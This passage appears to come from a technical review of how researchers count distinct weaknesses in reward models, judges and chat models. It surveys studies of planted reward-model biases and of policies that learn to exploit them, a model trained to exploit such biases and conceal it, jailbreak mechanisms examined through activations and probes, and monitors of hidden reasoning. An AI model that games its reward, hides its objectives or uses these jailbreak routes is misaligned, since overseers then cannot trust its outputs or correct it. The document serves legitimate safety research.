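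Counts of biases also depend on how strict the final test is. Lai, Ou and colleagues (*BiasScope*, 2026) ran a similar search on seven judges that choose the better of two answers, and reported 14 to 48 biases in each. They too had a language model merge similar descriptions. But they accepted a bias if adding it to the worse answers raised the judge's error rate by any amount, so an edit with no real effect would pass about half the time. The judge with 48 biases was already wrong on 48.6% of the original pairs, close to random guessing.

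### Did the search miss anything?

To estimate what their search might miss, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy planted three biases in an ordinary reward model, favoring agreeable opening words, section headings and lists. They also used the same model as the judge. When an answer had the planted feature, they raised its reward score by a fixed amount and lowered its judge score by the same amount. They added random noise to represent everything else that affects scores. Then they checked whether the language model's initial proposals included the planted feature.

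They report recall, the share of attempts that succeeded, only as points on a graph. Each point represents ten attempts, so the rates are imprecise. Eight successes out of ten, for example, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 49% to 94%. The language model could still identify the agreeable openings when the noise was much stronger than the planted signal. Recall was highest when some of the sampled answers had the feature and others did not, and lower when almost all or almost none had it.

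Success under heavy noise is weaker evidence that the search can detect biases from the scores. If the scores reveal almost nothing about a feature, the language model is probably naming it because it is easy to notice. The researchers infer that the proposals don't depend strictly on what separates high-scoring answers from low-scoring ones. Repeating the test with no planted bias would show how often the model names these features anyway.

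The test also covers only the initial proposals, whereas many of the biases in Skywork-V2-8B probably emerged in later rounds. Eleven of the 17 candidates appeared in fewer than 10% of the sampled answers, and five, including the extra spaces, were essentially absent. The recall of the whole search is therefore unknown. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy conclude that they probably haven't missed any obvious and pervasive biases, which is reasonable for features as visible as headings. But the total number of subtler biases is still unknown, so we can't calculate what share of them the search found.

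### Which planted flaws a policy discovers

Reinforcement learning is also a search for a verifier's flaws, and planted flaws can show how many of them it finds. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy with a judge that scores answers against a list of criteria. They planted one flaw per run by setting

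reward = judge's score + 0.5 × bonus,

where the bonus is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. They considered the flaw exploited once two things had happened: the reward had pulled away from the judge's own score, and the feature had become common among top-scoring answers. The table shows the training step at which this happened.

| Planted preference | Instruction following (VerInstruct) | Medical questions (HealthBench) |
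|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Warm phrases | Not exploited | 68 |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |
| A fixed format | 301 | Not exploited |

The policy exploited six of the eight planted flaws. On medical questions, it exploited the preference for warm phrases before any other flaw, but it never exploited that preference on instruction-following tasks. Whether a policy exploits a flaw therefore depends on the task as well as the verifier.

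Under group relative policy optimization, a bonus has an effect only if some answers in a group earn it and others don't, so a flaw that rewards a rare feature can go unexploited. If 10% of answers have the feature, 57% of groups of eight will contain at least one such answer, but if 0.1% have it, fewer than 1% of groups will. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that warm phrases were too rare in instruction following, and the fixed format too rare in medical answers, for the policy to discover the bonus. They did not test this, but the policy produced warm phrases 98.7% of the time when asked, so inability can't explain why it didn't learn to use them. Training the policy to use warm phrases in a few percent of its answers, then repeating the run, would show whether rarity was the obstacle.

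The timing of the other six seems to depend on how often the feature accompanied good answers early in training. For the first 60 steps, the researchers divided the odds of the feature among successful answers by its odds among unsuccessful ones. The ratio was 0.53 and 0.57 in the two self-praise runs, where exploitation took more than 450 steps to emerge, and between 0.86 and 1.09 in the other four. Within each task, the policy always exploited features with higher ratios earlier. This makes sense because training reinforces whole answers, including habits that happen to accompany success, but six runs are too few to rule out other explanations. The size of the bonus also matters. On medical questions, the policy exploited the preference for particular words at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.

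The flaws that took longest to emerge did the most damage. The policy scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training without a planted flaw, but only 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. A developer who watched only the first 200 steps would have seen three of the eight flaws exploited and missed self-praise in both tasks. The share of flaws found could be even lower in a verifier with several flaws at once, if the policy learned to exploit only one of them.

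Planted flaws can also show how unreliable it is to count weaknesses by their descriptions. Wang, Hao and colleagues gave the training logs to AI agents that did not know which flaw was present. Six agents examined the run with warm phrases on medical questions, and their labels included verbosity, text formatting, padding and friendly closings. One agent used the label "format template" for two different flaws, the fixed format in one task and self-praise in the other. Merging reports by name would have split one flaw into several and combined two others. Some of the labels may describe real side effects, though, because answers could have become longer as well as warmer.

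### One disposition, many weaknesses

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) planted biases in a language model by teaching it that reward models have certain biases, then training it to exploit them and hide this. Four teams of people then investigated the model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* and released the model.

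They first trained it on artificial documents describing 52 supposed biases, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, even when it is unsuitable, or for answers that recommend films. They then sampled several answers to each of many ordinary prompts and counted how many of the biases each answer exploited. They trained the model to favour the answers with the highest counts using direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They held five biases out of this second stage by removing every example where their classifier flagged that any of the five could apply.

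The model exploited the five held-out biases more, as well as five of the others. It had read about the held-out biases, but the second stage had never rewarded it for exploiting them. It seems to have learned a general tendency to do whatever it believes reward models favour.

This disposition does not always generalize. When the researchers replaced preference optimization with ordinary fine-tuning on the high-count answers, exploitation of the held-out biases fell below its level after the first stage. They suspect their filter let through some examples where a held-out bias could have applied but did not, which would teach the model to ignore that bias. They also tested new biases by describing them in news articles within the prompt. The model was only slightly more likely to follow a preference when the article attributed it to a reward model rather than to someone else, and the difference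 could be due to chance.

Even so, the experiment shows that an attacker with one disposition can exploit many separate weaknesses, the reverse of many wordings exploiting one weakness. If a verifier really had these biases and stopped giving credit for chocolate, it would still give credit for film recommendations. But retraining the policy to lose its disposition could stop every attack at once. A developer might conclude that the attacks had shared a weakness, but the verifier would still have all its flaws, and the next policy could exploit them.

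Measurements inside the attacker can be misleading in the same way. Sheshadri and colleagues found a feature that became active when the attacker exploited several unrelated biases, including biases toward needless decimal places and encouragement to vote. The feature suggests that the attacks have a common cause in the attacker, but it is not evidence that they exploit a shared flaw in a verifier. It also responds to chemistry and other technical text, so even the common cause is uncertain.

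### How planted flaws differ from natural ones

Planted flaws may be unusually easy to detect. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) tested a search on a model trained to exploit the 52 biases. They compared its next-word scores with the original model's on unrelated text and listed the words whose scores rose most often. A single pass, not aimed at any particular bias, found words related to about a third of the 52. This recall figure has a known denominator, but it measures how many of an attacker's habits the search can detect, and a related word is only a clue to the habit behind it.

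The figure may also be too optimistic. Kocher and colleagues cite Minder and colleagues' argument that training a model on one narrow subject makes the change unrealistically easy to detect. Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakens the traces of the change, and an earlier search method did worse on models trained that way.

Someone also has to describe a flaw before planting it, so the test leaves out flaws that nobody can put into words. Such flaws may be common, since about half of the strings used to repair Omni-Judge fitted none of the patterns Li and colleagues had noticed. A search that works by proposing descriptions would probably find most planted flaws but miss many that nobody can describe.

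Planted flaws are also easier to separate than natural biases, such as those towards length and confidence, which may overlap. In the experiments by Wang, Hao and colleagues, the flaw is its own term in the reward, so deleting that term removes the flaw completely and changes nothing else. A fix-transfer test on several such flaws would always show them to be distinct.

A more realistic test would plant flaws through the reward model's training data, for example by altering preferences to favour one feature on some topics and another feature elsewhere. The planted flaws would then share parameters with each other and with the model's natural biases. They might also merge, so the investigator would have to use fix transfer to count the distinct flaws that training had created, and take that count as the denominator.

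## Grouping attacks by what happens inside the model

Unlike planted flaws, natural flaws don't come with labels, so an investigator has to infer which attacks share one. Anyone with access to a model's weights can look for evidence in its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing an input. Two attacks with different wording might produce similar activations because they exploit the same flaw, but they might also do so for other reasons. Most of the published evidence comes from image classifiers and chat models rather than verifiers.

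### Grouping images by what the classifier relied on

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, studied two image classifiers that were both good at recognising horses. One was a neural network and the other an older kind of model called a Fisher vector classifier. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really watching its trainer's reactions.)

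To find out what the older classifier relied on, they began by making a relevance map of each horse image, which divides the classifier's score for "horse" among the pixels. The calculation starts from the score and works backwards. Each unit passes its relevance to the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions:

relevance of i = sum over j of (contribution of i to j / all contributions to j) × relevance of j.

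The relevance values of all the pixels add up to the score. Next, the researchers shrank the maps to the same size and applied spectral clustering, which links similar maps and looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them. The method produces a series of numbers called eigenvalues, and a large jump in the series indicates how many well-separated groups there are, so the researchers didn't have to fix the number in advance. Finally, they looked at the images in each group.

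They found four groups. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, it relied on a source tag, a copyright mark in the corner of about a fifth of the horse images. One of these two contained portrait images and the other landscape images, presumably because the tag ends up in a different place on the shrunken map. The method found a flaw that nobody had noticed in a widely used dataset, but counted it twice.

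Editing the images confirmed that the older classifier relied on the tag. Cutting it out of horse images greatly weakened the classifier's decision, and pasting it onto a picture of a car changed the verdict from "car" to "horse". The neural network ignored the tag but recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that its software added to make images square. The researchers missed this when they inspected the maps by hand and found it only through the clustering.

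Relevance maps can separate inputs that response vectors cannot. The classifier's verdict was "horse" whether it relied on the rider or the tag, so the verdicts would not have distinguished the groups. Maps of text are harder to compare, though, because the same position in two answers can hold unrelated words. Length is also a property of the whole answer, so a map might spread the effect of length over every word of filler. The three padded answers to the made-up verifier could then have different maps even though they exploit the same weakness.

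### Refusal as a kind of verdict

More recent studies of activations mostly concern jailbreaks, prompts that get a chat model to answer requests it should refuse. Like a verifier, the chat model has learned when to accept and when to reject, so dozens of jailbreak styles might likewise exploit dozens of weaknesses in its safety training, or only a few.

A chat model can often refuse a request based on its topic, while a verifier has to check whether an answer is correct, which probably gives it more ways to fail. A jailbreak succeeds only if the model writes something harmful, so researchers need a separate grader to judge the output, and that grader can make mistakes. But a jailbreak's effect is easier to isolate, because researchers can present the same harmful request with and without it.

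### One direction that stops many jailbreaks

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) tried 25 types of jailbreak with 352 harmful requests on four chat models. For the types that worked well, they recorded the activations in a middle layer at the end of each prompt, with and without the jailbreak, and took the difference. When they plotted these differences, they clustered by jailbreak type.

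The clusters reveal little about weaknesses, because most jailbreak types use a fixed template, and similar text tends to produce similar activations. In two of the models, types with related themes, such as evil characters or fictional settings, also lay close together. Ball and colleagues point out that sorting the jailbreaks by meaning would give much the same groups. One type used a different string of machine-generated gibberish for each request, and its prompts still formed a cluster, but they all visibly contained gibberish. Comparing successful and failed prompts of the same type would be more informative, because the style of the text would be roughly constant.

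Next, they averaged the differences for each type to get a "jailbreak vector". They took 20 jailbreaks of each type that had previously succeeded and subtracted one type's vector from the activations at every token while the model processed the prompt and wrote its reply. They also added the vectors to harmful requests to see whether this would make the model answer. The table shows success rates, with ranges covering the vectors from different types. The rate before subtraction was 100% because they used only jailbreaks that had succeeded.

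| Model | Jailbreak vector subtracted | Random vector subtracted | Jailbreak vector added | Random vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 0–13% | 66% | 34–83% | 3% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0–14% | 57% | 43–89% | 19% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0–0.4% | 61% | 27–93% | 0% |
| MPT 7B | 0–11% | 71% | 41–69% | 19% |

The figures for subtraction combine each vector's own jailbreak type with 11 to 13 others. Even if all the surviving jailbreaks came from the other types, those types would succeed at most 15% of the time, so the effect transfers between types. Similar wording can't explain this, because the vector from the gibberish stopped every jailbreak in the test on all three models where the researchers tried it.

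They correctly conclude that the jailbreaks share a common component, but that component may not be a weakness. Each vector is the difference between a prompt the model usually answers and one it usually refuses, so it includes whatever distinguishes answering from refusing as well as the jailbreak's specific effects. Subtracting the vector could push the model towards refusal regardless of how the jailbreak worked.

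The subtraction would then resemble raising the made-up verifier's passing score, which stops attacks on both weaknesses. The random vectors rule out noise alone as the explanation, but not general strictness. Ruling that out would require checking that the models still answered harmless requests after the subtraction, and the researchers' main results cover only harmful ones. Fein and colleagues did check general accuracy when they used linear probes to remove directions from reward models. The low-dimensional pattern that Li and colleagues reported in judges' activity could likewise reflect the verdict rather than cause it.

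Ball and colleagues also tested a more specific explanation, that jailbreaks work by weakening the model's representation of a request as harmful. They built a direction from the difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. Most of the effective jailbreaks reduced the match between this direction and the activations at the end of the prompt, but the size of the reduction did not predict success. Two of the types with the largest reductions succeeded 79% and 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B, while a type with a small reduction on Qwen succeeded 97% of the time. The direction may partly measure refusal, since the paper cites a finding by Arditi and colleagues that activations at the end of the prompt encode the decision to refuse. When Ball and colleagues instead averaged activations over the whole request, the reduction was smaller in three of the four models.

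### Probes that fail on unfamiliar jailbreaks

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes (small classifiers that read a model's activations) to predict which prompts would succeed. On new prompts made with methods seen in training, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three of the five models and at least 70% for the other two.

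The researchers then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful methods and tested them on the tenth. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and the probes often did worse than random guessing. The exception was a Mistral model that, according to the paper, had no safety fine-tuning. Kirch and colleagues infer that different methods exploit different features of the prompt, though they accept that the methods might share a feature their probes could not detect.

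Another possible explanation for the failures is that the probes learned to recognise the method instead of what makes prompts succeed. A probe could do well this way because success rates varied greatly between methods. On one Llama model, for example, the median method worked 4% of the time and the best one 40%. Suppose half the training prompts use method A, which succeeds 90% of the time, and half use method B, which succeeds 10% of the time. A probe that always predicts success for A and failure for B is right 90% of the time. If method C resembles B in wording but succeeds 90% of the time, the probe will predict failure for C and be right only 10% of the time, even if A and C exploit the same weakness.

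Kirch and colleagues balanced successes and failures across the whole dataset, but recognising the attack method can still help to predict success. Balancing them within each method would remove this shortcut.

They also changed the model's activations until the probe predicted success or failure. With the best probes, changes toward predicted success nearly doubled the baseline success rate, and changes toward predicted failure reduced it. Both had little effect on a test of general knowledge. The probes therefore detect something that affects refusal. But the researchers ran this experiment on 100 plain harmful requests without jailbreaks, so it can't show whether a probe trained on one jailbreak method can stop another.

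### Why both results can be true

The two experiments measure different kinds of transfer. Ball and colleagues asked whether a change to the model that stops one type of jailbreak also stops others. Kirch and colleagues asked whether the features that predict success for some methods also predict it for an unfamiliar one. If different jailbreaks lead the model to the same decision by different routes, the first answer could be yes and the second no.

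In the made-up verifier, for example, a probe trained only on answers that pass or fail because of their length would learn to count words, so it would wrongly predict that the 65-word assertive answer fails. Yet lowering the final score stops both kinds of attack. An investigator who looked only at the final score would therefore count one weakness, while one who looked only at the probe's failure might count two. Two is correct here, but the probe would have failed in the same way if it had only learned to recognise the wording of the padded answers.

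A verifier accepts both correct answers and successful attacks, so comparing its activations on the two removes much of the activity that only reflects the verdict. An investigator could compute one direction from the difference in activations between correct answers and padded wrong answers that the verifier accepted, and another from the difference between correct answers and assertive wrong answers that it accepted. Both directions might still contain a signal that the answer is wrong, since a verifier can represent an error and approve the answer anyway. Comparing rejected wrong answers with and without padding would help isolate the effect of padding. The investigator could then remove each direction in turn and see which attacks stop working, while checking that the verifier still accepts correct answers.

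### Tracing paths through the model

A single vector summarises activity at one layer, so it can miss differences in how two attacks produce the same result. An attribution graph records more of the process. Its nodes are features inside the model, and its edges show estimates of how strongly one feature influences another.

Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, made such graphs for 30 pairs of prompts, each with one harmless prompt and one attack, on Llama-2-7B-chat. They multiplied the weights of the edges along each path to get its strength. Their measure of "path rerouting" takes the 20 strongest paths for the harmless prompt and averages

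|strength under attack − original strength| / original strength.

Rerouting correlated with success (correlation 0.46, p = 0.010), while three simpler measures, such as the number of newly active features, did not correlate significantly. But only four of the 30 attacks succeeded. All four moved gradually from a harmless topic to a harmful request, and the attacks that used role play or told the model to ignore its instructions all failed. The experiment therefore can't show whether successful attacks of different types follow different paths.

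Among the 11 attacks that changed topic in this way, the four successes had rerouting scores of at least 0.88, and the failures scored at most 0.67. An unrelated measure would rank the four successes highest only once in 330 times, but the researchers chose this subset after seeing the results. The labels are also uncertain because two of the four successful replies began like disclaimers, although the researchers report that both continued with technical content.

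A larger problem is that the two prompts in a pair differ in topic as well as in whether they contain an attack, so rerouting may partly measure how much the text changed. Wagle and colleagues tried 500 more pairs with unrelated topics, and the graphs in each pair shared no paths that could be compared. The measure was exactly zero for all 500, including the 42 successful attacks. Comparing each attack with the same harmful request in plain wording would remove most of the difference in topic.

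The researchers tested whether the features they had found caused the attacks to succeed. For each of the four successes, they switched off the three features the attack had activated most strongly, but the model never refused. They suspect that the effect is spread over many features, and the three accounted for only about 15% of the newly activated strength. The features may also have had nothing to do with success. The graphs covered only the model's early layers, so they may have left out the features that mattered most.

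In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) trained classifiers on different layers to distinguish jailbreaks from harmless prompts, but they state that a layer where this is easy need not be a cause of the jailbreak. They then took a Llama model whose safety training had been disabled and skipped the layers with the strongest signals. This blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts, so the change did not simply stop the model from answering. But the 78% figure combines all the jailbreaks, and we cannot tell from it whether they depend on the same layers for the same reason.

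### Flaws in the data and flaws in one copy

An investigator can also learn about an attack's cause by trying it on retrained copies of the same model. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to separate two kinds of weakness in image classifiers. Some attacks make tiny changes to patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the label in the training data. Others exploit an accidental flaw in one trained model. Copies trained on the same data from different random starting points should share the first kind of weakness but not the second.

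For each attack, the researchers averaged the predictions of four copies for the original image and for the altered one. They then calculated

score = distance between the two average predictions / usual distance for ordinary images of the two classes.

A score near 1 means that the copies react as if the image had changed class, so the attack probably uses patterns in the data. A score near 0 means that the copies barely react, so the attack probably exploits a blind spot in the original model. Tests with small random changes to the image support this interpretation. When the researchers flipped, cropped or recoloured attacks that they had designed not to affect the copies, the original model returned to the correct label about 86% of the time, compared with less than 5% for ordinary attacks.

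The mix of weaknesses depended on the strength of the attack. Among successful attacks, 64% scored below 0.1 when the changes to the images were smallest, but only 0.2% did when the changes were eight times as large. Anyone who collected only strong attacks would have seen almost no sign of the blind spots.

Crawford and colleagues then found a repair that works on one kind of weakness but not the other. The repair, sharpness-aware minimization, is a training method that favours parameters that can shift slightly with little change in performance. It cut the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.1 from 64% to 28% at the smallest attack size. Fewer attacks succeeded overall, so the number scoring below 0.1 fell by roughly three quarters, while the number scoring 0.1 or higher rose by about a quarter. The size of change needed to exploit patterns in the data stayed at about 0.013, on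 a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Training on attacks raised it to 0.051.

This is better evidence of two weaknesses than a difference in activity would be, because a repair affected them differently. But it doesn't give a full count of weaknesses. If a reward model learned from its training data to favour long answers and confident ones, every copy would probably favour both, and the score would group the two biases together. Crawford and colleagues also expect many attacks to fall between their two kinds, and warn that the score may fail for models whose behaviour varies a lot between training runs. They tested only image classifiers, and retraining a large verifier four times would cost far more.

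The distinction would still help a developer choose a repair. If an attack on a verifier works on every retrained copy, training again on the same data probably won't remove the flaw. If it works on only one copy, requiring several copies to agree might be enough to block it.

### How reliable the tools are in late 2026

Researchers who study the inside of models have become less ambitious about explaining them completely. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's team moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting bad behaviour that a model does not reveal in its written reasoning. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

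One reason for Anthropic's shift is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss bad behaviour. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly, which implies that even monitoring is unfinished. Counting weaknesses is harder than monitoring, because a monitor can be useful if it only detects that something is wrong, whereas an investigator who groups attacks by weakness has to know why each one worked. For now, similar activity during two attacks is a good reason to test whether one repair stops both, but it isn't enough to show that without the test.
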